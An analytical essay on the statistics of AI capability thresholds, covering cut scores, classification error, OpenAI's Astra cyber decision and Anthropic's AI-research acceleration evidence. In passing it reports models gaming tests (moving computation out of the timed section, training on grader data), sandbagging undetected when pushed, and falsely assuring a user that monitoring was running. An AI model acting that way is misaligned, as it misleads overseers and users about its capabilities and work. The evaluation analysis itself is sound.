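A human baseline means little unless we know who the people were, how many took part, and what time and tools they had. The Mythos Preview system card gives none of these details for the experts who scored 0.221. They got nearly four out of five questions wrong, which might mean the questions were very hard, many were outside the experts' specialities, or the experts had too little time. A model's beating them would mean something different in each case.

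The same card contains a much better baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had set a task on predicting and designing biological sequences for 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning and biology, and had told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Models got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a budget of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Dyno graded both with the same rubric, and the sequences were unpublished, so no model could have memorised them.

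Anthropic chose two cut scores from this group, the 75th percentile and the best human result. Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts beat the 75th percentile on both parts of the task, but didn't beat the best human result on either. The best result is the less stable cut score because it depends on how many people took part. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten people will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 57 about 2.3, so a developer could raise the cut score by recruiting more people. A percentile doesn't rise with group size in this way, but the choice of the 75th still needs to be justified.

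Even a carefully collected human baseline connects a score to a threshold only if the threshold is about matching the people tested. Anthropic described the sequence task as "necessary but insufficient" evidence that a model could design novel biological sequences, which is only one part of making a novel weapon.

### Words that a better test cannot sharpen

If the ladder's label had read "not for heavy people" instead of giving a limit of 100 kilos, the man could weigh himself on a perfect scale and still not know whether to climb.

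Several thresholds have this problem. For its Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and one route to the High level involves "reasonably hardened targets". If a model breaks into six of twenty hardened systems, further tests can refine the estimate of its 30% success rate, but they can't determine whether six counts as "many". When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, the published evidence included attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. It isn't clear that two counts as "many", but a model can also reach Critical through a condition on novel attacks, which doesn't mention a number of systems.

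Putting a number in the threshold only partly helps. Anthropic interprets "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as roughly two years of progress in one. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic still concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. It estimated that the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. That argument depends on what should count as progress as well as on facts. A company that measured progress by the amount of code its staff wrote could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey.

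The clearest case is the threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" certain attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already do this, since they make such people more productive in general. It applied a stricter reading, in which the help must make a major difference, as continuous access to a world-leading expert would, and found that the model had not crossed the threshold. It added that it would probably revise the wording. The finding depended on which reading Anthropic chose, and better tests could not have shown which one was right.

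Thresholds can also leave part of the comparison unspecified. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* raises the question of whether a threshold for automating attacks on hardened targets refers to a novice using the model or an expert. Developers who do specify the comparison may choose different ones. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic against those of 2023, so a model could in principle cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

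In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want experts to be able to agree, once the results are in, on whether a model has crossed a threshold. People should settle what the threshold means while they are designing the test, before they know which interpretation would suit them. This is good advice but hard to follow completely. Even with the paper's own example, a model that can move through a network "undetected with high probability by standard security solutions", people could still disagree about what counts as "high" and "standard".

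### A panel for a capability threshold

No developer appears to have published a formal standard-setting exercise for a capability threshold, including a description of the panel, the method and the judges' ratings, though a little-noticed one may exist.

A developer could run such an exercise for the long virology tasks by recruiting a dozen virologists and biosecurity specialists and having them describe a model that only just gives a novice significant help. They would then estimate how many points that model would earn on each part of the grading rubric, as testing bodies already do for essay questions. The cut score might still be 0.80, but it would come with reasons and a published spread of opinion. For "many hardened systems", a panel could list twenty systems in advance and decide how many successful attacks would count as "many".

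The panel would face a harder task than most exam judges, because teachers have known many borderline pupils but nobody has knowingly worked with a borderline model. The doubts about imaginary candidates are therefore stronger here. Zieky and Perie also require that judges have no personal reason to be strict or lenient when they assess real candidates. A developer's own staff would fail that requirement, because their employer benefits from a higher cut score. Outside judges would need to read the test, but a developer has good reason to show very few people a detailed rubric for acquiring a dangerous virus.

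## Calculating how often the gate decides wrongly

Once a test has a cut score and a standard error, a developer can calculate how often the test will put a model on the wrong side of the cut. Suppose the cut score is 0.80, the standard error is 0.05 and errors are normally distributed. A model with a true score of 0.82 should score above the cut, but it will score below whenever measurement error lowers its score by more than 0.02, or 0.4 standard errors. This happens 34% of the time. For a model with a true score of 0.90, the error would have to exceed 0.10, or two standard errors, so the developer will wrongly clear it only about 2% of the time.

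In psychometrics, classification accuracy is the chance that a decision is correct, and classification consistency is the chance that two equivalent tests lead to the same decision, whether or not it is correct. For the model at 0.82, accuracy is 66%. Both tests will flag it 43% of the time (0.66 × 0.66) and both will clear it 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34), so consistency is 55%, hardly better than the 50% that two coin tosses would give.

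A developer can measure consistency by running two equivalent tests, but has to estimate accuracy with a statistical model because nobody can observe the true score. High accuracy doesn't make a test valid. The faulty bathroom scale classifies the man on the ladder with close to 100% accuracy, because his true score on that scale is 98.

The 34% is the chance that the developer clears a model whose true score is 0.82. The chance that a cleared model is above the line is a different number, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the true score was 0.82 and a 70% chance that it was 0.70. A result below 0.80 then lowers the chance that it is 0.82 from 30% to about 13%.

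### Accuracy for a whole group

An exam board usually wants one accuracy figure for all its candidates, and it can seldom test everybody twice. The best-known way to get the figure from a single sitting comes from Livingston and Lewis (1995), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*. They replace the real test with an imaginary one of equal reliability, made up of equally difficult right-or-wrong questions. The number of questions it needs is the effective test length:

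effective length = ((mean − lowest possible score) × (highest possible score − mean) − reliability × variance) / (variance × (1 − reliability))

The tester then estimates how true scores are spread across the group and calculates what results a person with each true score would get on the imaginary test. Comparing those results with the true scores gives accuracy, and comparing two sets of results gives consistency. In an earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (1993), the estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases.

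Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, applied the method to a state science test that 4,178 pupils had taken. The test was worth up to 61 points, with a mean of 35.7, a variance of 91.6 and a reliability of 0.848, so its effective length was about 59 questions. Three illustrative cut scores divided the pupils into four levels. By Livingston and Lewis's method, the test put only 79% of pupils in the right level, and a second test would have put 71% in the same level as the first. Most testers would consider a reliability of 0.85 respectable, yet about one pupil in ten ended up too high and another one in ten too low. (A gate with one cut score would do better, because there are fewer lines to fall on the wrong side of.)

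Lee also found that consistency is lowest when the cut score lies where many test-takers score. This is a problem for capability thresholds, because developers tend to set them just beyond what current models can do, and the next few models then score close to them.

For a cut score at the group's average, a simpler method that assumes bell curves, described by Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, reduces to two short formulas (with angles in radians):

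consistency = 1/2 + arcsin(reliability) / π

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

The mixed group of learner drivers, with a reliability of 0.84, gives 82% consistency and 87% accuracy. The group of similar learners, with a reliability of 0.36, gives 62% consistency and 70% accuracy. The typical error is 4 marks in both groups, but more of the similar learners are close enough to the pass mark for a 4-mark error to change their result.

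A group figure can also hide the mistakes that matter most. In an example from Lee and Harris, 95% of a population has mastered a subject, so a tester who passes everyone is right 95% of the time but wrong about every person who has not mastered it. Similarly, if 95% of a developer's models are below a threshold, clearing every model without testing is 95% accurate but misses every dangerous one. A developer therefore needs separate false-negative and false-positive figures for the model at hand, at each true score it might plausibly have.

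### Lowering the operating cut

A developer worried about false negatives can keep 0.80 as the score that corresponds to the capability threshold but act at a lower score, the operating cut. With an operating cut of 0.72, the gate misses a model exactly at the threshold only when the model scores more than 1.6 standard errors below 0.80, which happens 5% of the time. The lower cut also produces a large number of false positives.

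| True score | Correct decision | Wrong decisions with a cut of 0.80 | Wrong decisions with a cut of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Clear | 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.70 | Clear | 2% | 34% |
| 0.75 | Clear | 16% | 73% |
| 0.78 | Clear | 34% | 88% |
| 0.80 | Flag | 50% | 5% |
| 0.82 | Flag | 34% | 2% |
| 0.90 | Flag | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A more precise test can give the same protection while wrongly flagging fewer models. Halving the standard error to 0.025 takes about four times as many items. An operating cut of 0.76 then gives the same protection at the threshold, and the chance of wrongly flagging a model at 0.75 falls from 73% to 34%.

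Anthropic used a margin like this, though without a formula, when it judged Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 too close to the acceptable limit of 2.8 to rule the capability out.

The margin of 0.08 covers only random error. Suppose weak elicitation lowers every model's score by 0.10, so that a model at the threshold averages 0.70 on the test. The operating cut of 0.72 will then clear that model 66% of the time instead of 5%. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes the related argument that developers who rely on a model's inability need a large margin of safety, because people may build better scaffolds after release. The standard error can't be used to determine how large this second margin should be.

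### What sixty failures allow

In some tests of dangerous ability, the model fails a hard task on every attempt. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the success rate was exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn against this and favour methods that still give a sensible interval when a model gets everything wrong or everything right.

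One way to interpret a run of failures is to calculate which success rates would make it unlikely. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a success rate of 5% and 60 attempts, this is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so 60 failures only just rule out a 5% success rate at the conventional 95% confidence level. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 60 attempts 55% of the time.

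Drug researchers have a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit on its frequency is about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed the rule in 1975, and regulators now require it for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for more than 30 patients, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect. The same question applies when an AI evaluator has seen no successes.

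Whether an upper limit of 5% is reassuring depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt takes months in a laboratory, nobody will make 300 of them, but an attacker with a few computers could make 300 attempts on a piece of software in a week. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

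The attempts also have to be independent. If a missing tool made the task impossible, all sixty failures had the same cause, and the evaluator has learned about as much as from one. Sixty attempts at one task also reveal little about other tasks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) examines tests in which a model tries each problem many times. The results give a useful lower limit on the share of problems the model can ever solve. But when some problems remain unsolved, the upper limit stays close to 100%, because the model may have a small chance of solving each unsolved problem.

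### Why one success outweighs many failures

An evaluator can show that a model is able to do something by finding one arrangement of prompts and tools in which it succeeds, but showing that it can't would require covering every arrangement anybody might try, including scaffolds that don't exist yet. Sixty failures put an upper limit on the success rate only for the scaffold the evaluator used, and six thousand would tighten that limit without testing any other scaffold. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests set only a lower bound on capability.

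In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of attacking one type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from another project, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in 100% when it could try repeatedly. Nobody could have foreseen this increase from the error bar around the 5%.

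Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish any upper bound on capability, which is logically correct but too strong as a guide to practice. *Safety Cases* grants that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and few people would want more tests before agreeing. Failures can make a capability improbable, especially when the model fails by a wide margin after a serious effort to help it succeed.

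Barnett and Thiergart describe a more practical standard for misuse, in which evaluators need to find more of what a model can do than attackers will, but not everything. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. They can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not the intelligence service of a large state, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals the model.

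The evaluator also has to check each success, making sure that no human supplied the crucial idea, that the model wasn't repeating something it had memorised, and that it did the task rather than tricking the grader. Even then, a success establishes only what the model did.

### Combining several tests

Developers rarely rely on one test, so they need some rule for combining results, even an unwritten one. Suppose a developer has six tests, each of which misses a capable model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all six tests must flag the model, the developer will miss it 74% of the time (1 − 0.8^6). If one flag is enough, the developer will miss it only when all six tests do, which happens about once in 16,000 cases (0.2^6).

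The second rule misses far fewer capable models, but it produces many false positives. If each test wrongly flags an incapable model 10% of the time, at least one of the six will do so 47% of the time. With these numbers, requiring three flags out of six is a good compromise because it keeps both kinds of error below 2%.

These calculations assume that the tests err independently. Suppose instead that 10% of the time a single cause makes all six tests miss a capable model, and that the rest of the time they err independently, at a rate that keeps each test's overall miss rate at 20%. The developer would see the same error rate for each test as before, but the combined error rates would be very different.

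| Flags needed | Capable model missed: independent errors | Half of each test's misses shared | All misses shared | Incapable model flagged: independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 74% | 56% | 20% | 0.0001% |
| At least three | 1.7% | 10% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Any one | 0.006% | 10% | 20% | 47% |

Shared errors make the strictest rule less bad than it seemed and the most cautious rule much worse. If all the misses have the same cause, six tests are no better than one under any rule. A developer adding a sixth test should therefore choose one with different weaknesses, such as one that uses a different scaffold or grading method, even if it is slightly less accurate by itself.

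Refusals are a shared cause of this kind, as the biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrate. OpenAI ran four tests for its High threshold. One consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Refusals lowered Astra's scores on all four tests. The adjustment put Astra above the indicative threshold on three tests instead of two, and OpenAI treated it as High. Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates what the model knows, but overstating its knowledge is safer than understating it.

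OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns helping experts to develop novel threats or completing the whole process without human help. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It also tested a version trained not to refuse, to try to keep refusals from distorting the result. But all four tests require predictions from biological data, so their errors may well be correlated. A model that was poor at such predictions but good at designing organisms in some other way could fail all four. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to, which weakens any conclusion from low scores.

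### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It paused some internal work with the model and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), slowed its development until the company had the right safeguards. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had the capability.

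Acting on "cannot rule out" works like a low operating cut, and it likewise risks false positives. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, a false positive would have caused the disruption from the precautions. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Some of this disruption would have happened anyway because of the Hugging Face break-in.

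The perfect score on ExploitBench did not settle the question. The benchmark combines a model's progress over five attempts at each of 41 known flaws. This is reasonable for scoring an attacker who can retry, but it makes 100% easier to reach than scoring a single attempt would. OpenAI also found direct evidence of contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that one.

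Even without contamination, ExploitBench could not have shown that the model had the capability. It gives the model a description of each flaw, whereas the Critical threshold requires the model either to find unknown flaws itself or to carry out novel attacks from a broad instruction. The new set of 20 recent flaws reduced the problem of memorization but had the same limitation. While working on those tasks, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which was the most relevant result even though the set was not designed to measure it.

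The expert-led tests came much closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra succeeded within 12 hours.

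These precautions deal with most of the ways a success can mislead. The flaws were new, so Astra could not have memorised them. No expert supplied the method, and the final attack worked on the real product. The browser test also shows that a failure can mean little, because the experts would have recorded one with the same model and browser if they had stopped after 24 hours.

An outside company, Irregular, did record failures in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On a test using real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven in the hardest category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But if those seven are a fair sample, a model that can solve 35% of Elite challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7). The difficulty labels may not be a good guide either, because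 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and only 30% of the Medium ones.

OpenAI did not need to average Irregular's failures with its own successes. Treating a threshold as crossed whenever any one test is positive is a poor rule for noisy scores, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. But a verified attack on a real product is very unlikely to be a false positive. Irregular's results suggest that such successes are far from routine, which matters because the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

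## Judging a model that exceeds the tests

OpenAI could settle the question about Astra because an attack on a real browser either works or doesn't. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has no such demonstration, because no tester can watch AI replace a company's whole research staff, or double the pace of AI progress, in a day. Anthropic found in February, April and May 2026 that its models had not crossed the threshold, then announced in November that it had met the threshold. It changed its main evidence several times during that period because the models' abilities exceeded what the tests could measure.

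### Tests that every new model passes

Anthropic used a suite of automated research tasks to rule the capability out for its earlier models, reasoning that a model that failed the tasks lacked skills needed to speed up AI research. This approach could work only while new models might still fail. In April, Anthropic published these scores for Claude Mythos Preview and its two predecessors.

| Task | Level, in hours of expert work | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
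|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 300-fold = 40 hours | 252 | 190 | 399 |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | Below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up language model training | 4-fold = 4 to 8 hours | 16.5 | 34 | 51.9 |
| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 = 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

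Mythos Preview reached every level worth four or eight hours and two of the three worth 40 hours. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer show that a model fell short of the threshold, and left the suite out of the decision.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Item response theory predicts this when the items are far below the models' ability. On the earlier test of 20 items with a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 5 would get a perfect score 87% of the time, and a model with an ability of 7 would get one 98% of the time. Because both models would usually get a perfect score, seeing one barely helps the developer tell which model it has. Anthropic stopped reporting results on tasks that have a fixed maximum score for this reason.

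Most of the tasks in the table have no maximum score, and they still show Mythos Preview clearly ahead. But most could no longer be used to rule a capability out, because that requires a result that would count as failing. On the training task, Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the level fourfold. The compiler task was the only one a model could still fail. Strictly, one missing prerequisite is enough to rule a capability out, but Anthropic didn't argue this, and the argument would have been weak, because a model might speed up AI research a great deal without being able to write a compiler.

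High scores also needed more checking. On the training task, Mythos Preview moved the real computation outside the timed section. On the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check the best scores. It stopped reporting the suite's results in May, when it released Claude Opus 4.8.

### Sixteen members of staff

Because the tasks were no longer informative, Anthropic had based its February decision about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. This was a sensible question, since a model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff.

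Five of the 16 gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR preferred to describe the result as fifteen people who thought the chance was under 50% and one who had not said.

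"Under 50%" was also the most reassuring answer available, so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR rated this a significant problem and suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

It also doubted that staff could judge this accurately. Its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work, and it was especially sceptical of respondents' guesses about how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools.

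Several smaller problems pushed towards a reassuring result. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and staff read in its opening that their answers would be a main input on ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The likely effect is what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards the first value or expectation they meet. METR thought these features and the small sample were minor problems.

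METR also classed the follow-up as a minor issue and saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But checking only the worrying answers biases the total even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that four of 16 people think the model will qualify, and that one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people give worrying answers, of whom 3.2 mean them and 2.4 misread the question. The company talks to all of them and correctly removes the 2.4. The remaining 3.2 is below the true count of four because nobody checked with the worried people who misread the question and gave reassuring answers.

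Agreement among judges is usually a good sign if they reached it separately. The first answers imply that two randomly chosen respondents would have agreed at most 54% of the time. Afterwards, everyone who answered directly agreed, although no new evidence about the model had appeared in between. Even independent agreement could not have shown that the survey was reliable, because reliability depends on real differences between models, and all 16 opinions were about the same model. To find out whether its staff can tell models apart, Anthropic would have to ask the same question about several of them, including old ones that are obviously too weak.

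None of the 15 or 16 respondents said yes. If the 15 who answered directly were a random sample of the research staff, then at most about 18% of the staff would have said yes, with 95% confidence. This is a limit on how common the opinion is, not on the chance that the model qualifies, and interviewing 1,500 people wouldn't change that. All 15 could have put the chance at 40% and truthfully ticked "under 50%". They had also all formed their views using the same model at the same company, so their answers aren't independent evidence of how it would perform in conditions none of them had seen.

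METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. On the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but did not remove anything from it.)

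METR also objected to the argument itself. A model might speed up AI research dramatically without replacing anybody, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. A survey that asks whether a model could replace a junior researcher would not detect this.

### One yes and four maybes

In April Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffold. This time Anthropic did not follow up on the answers, though it suspected the numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had in February.

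Leaving the first answers unrevised allows a rough comparison. Five of 16 people gave a worrying first answer about Opus 4.6, and at most five of 18 did about Mythos Preview, which was far stronger by nearly every other measure. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, and samples this small could hide a large change. Still, a survey that gives similar results for two models so different in capability isn't a promising early warning.

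Anthropic gave the survey less weight this time. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because staff had used the model every day and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement from conversations and watching the work, and Anthropic conceded that its basis was "inherently difficult to make" legible to outsiders.

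It published some examples instead. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After finishing the useful work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of the same code to try to get a lucky timing. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best, openly mistaking measurement error for progress in a way no competent researcher would.

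Such examples show what goes wrong but not how often. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic chose five from problems that people had flagged in about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model kept assuring a user that it was monitoring some code changes for failures when the monitoring process had stopped. Anthropic also acknowledged the larger gap that such weaknesses bear on whether the model could replace researchers but don't show whether it was already speeding up their work.

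### One scale from hundreds of benchmarks

Anthropic built the capability index mentioned earlier to look for acceleration directly. It is a version of Epoch AI's public index with many internal benchmarks added. Unlike a single test, the index can still be used after models outgrow some of the tests in it. Suppose that older models took tests A and B, and newer ones took B and C. No model took both A and C, but the evaluator can use the results on B to work out how much stronger the newer models are, and from that how much harder C is than A. Exam boards link one year's paper to the next in the same way, by repeating some questions.

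The index is weakest where few tests overlap. Anthropic describes the link between its internal scores and those of other companies' models as sparse. The index also saturates unless someone keeps adding benchmarks hard enough for the newest model.

Anthropic calculated the pace of progress in four steps:

1. Take each model's highest score across its different settings.
2. Leave out every model that didn't set a new record.
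3. Choose a break point, then fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

The ratios of 1.86 to 4.3 given earlier come from three break points. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios. Progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

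The higher ratio depends on a single new model. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so a two-point error in its score changes the later slope by about 12 points a year, enough to lower the ratio from 4.3 to about 3.5. Choosing the earlier break reduces this problem, but only by averaging the jump with the slower progress before it.

The error bars are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic made them by refitting the model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with new benchmarks. For a simple average, the resulting interval would be half as wide as one that allowed for a new draw of benchmarks. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and Mythos Preview's score changed when the benchmarks did. The outside analysis put the score at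 about 161, based on Anthropic's graph. For Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The difference equals about two months of progress at the earlier rate.

More fundamentally, it is unclear what "twice as fast" means on such a scale. The ratio of two slopes stays the same if the zero point or the size of the unit changes, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it can change if one end of the scale is stretched. For example, if models gained 15 points one year and 30 the next, the ratio is 2. But if each point in the upper range represents half as much real progress, the pace hasn't changed. The item response model fixes the spacing between points only by assuming that its curve has the right shape, and there is no independent measure of AI progress to check that assumption against.

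### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic designed the index to rule out acceleration. It reasoned that if general capabilities were not improving faster, AI could not be speeding them up, and that if they were, someone would have to find out why. The first part of this argument is good but not airtight, because AI assistance could be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as ideas becoming harder to find. That flaw didn't matter in April, because the index showed an acceleration the first time Anthropic published it. The decision therefore depended on finding the cause, and there was no instrument for that.

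Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. Two came up earlier: staff said in interviews that the main advances came from human research, and even a fourfold gain in their productivity would raise overall progress by less than a factor of two. The third was that several early reports of Mythos Preview making a major discovery on its own turned out to be less significant when someone followed them up. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only the positive claims. The follow-up to the February survey was also one-sided, but that was not acknowledged at the time.

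The remaining reason creates a problem for the index. Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, and any AI help came from earlier models. Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to its successors. So a slope ratio can't show how much the model under assessment will contribute to research. By the time the index reflects that contribution, the model has already helped to build the next one.

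The interviews were the most direct evidence, but also the hardest for Anthropic to substantiate publicly, because the details would have helped competitors. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail.

Meanwhile, productivity figures kept rising. In a July note, Kwa (2026) of METR analyzed Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model in the note implied that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, doubling output per researcher is not the same as doubling progress, for the reasons Anthropic gave in April.

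### Measuring ability in hours

METR's best-known measure avoids some of these difficulties. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and s is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. This is the item response curve with difficulty based on how long people take instead of how models performed. The scale therefore doesn't depend on a small family of related models, and "four hours" is easier for a reader to interpret than 158.3 points. But it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models.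 NIST's results on human difficulty labels suggest that this assumption can fail badly, although working time may well be a better guide to difficulty for models than a question writer's label.

This measure saturates too. Suppose the set's ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and s is still 0.6. Based on those tasks alone, a model that solves seven of them has a time horizon of 43 hours. Solving eight would raise the estimate to 79 hours and solving nine to 202, so one more task could turn two working weeks into five. If a model solved all ten, the estimate would have no upper limit.

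Longer tasks would solve this problem, but they are expensive because someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. METR added some in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1 and removed flawed tasks. It had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After the revision, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Some of that difference is real acceleration, and some may come from the change of tasks, much as the index's results depend on which benchmarks are selected.

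A time horizon also describes what one model can do by itself on tidy tasks that a program or a rubric can score. It may well be relevant to the threshold, but it can't show whether a company's research is going twice as fast.

By September, METR's own tests made up a small part of its assessments. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, and added a few tasks of its own. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure.

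### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its next assessment, METR relied instead on Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and on about fifteen interviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

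The figure behind this again came from Anthropic's capability index, now with unreleased models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a slope ratio of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate somewhat from the previous public one, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives as about 1.7.

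A reading of 1.9 against a threshold of 2 presents much the same problem as the learner whose true score is one mark from the pass mark. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that interval leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The interval also covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The second explanation would mean that measurement invariance had failed, because the same score would represent different abilities in different companies' models.

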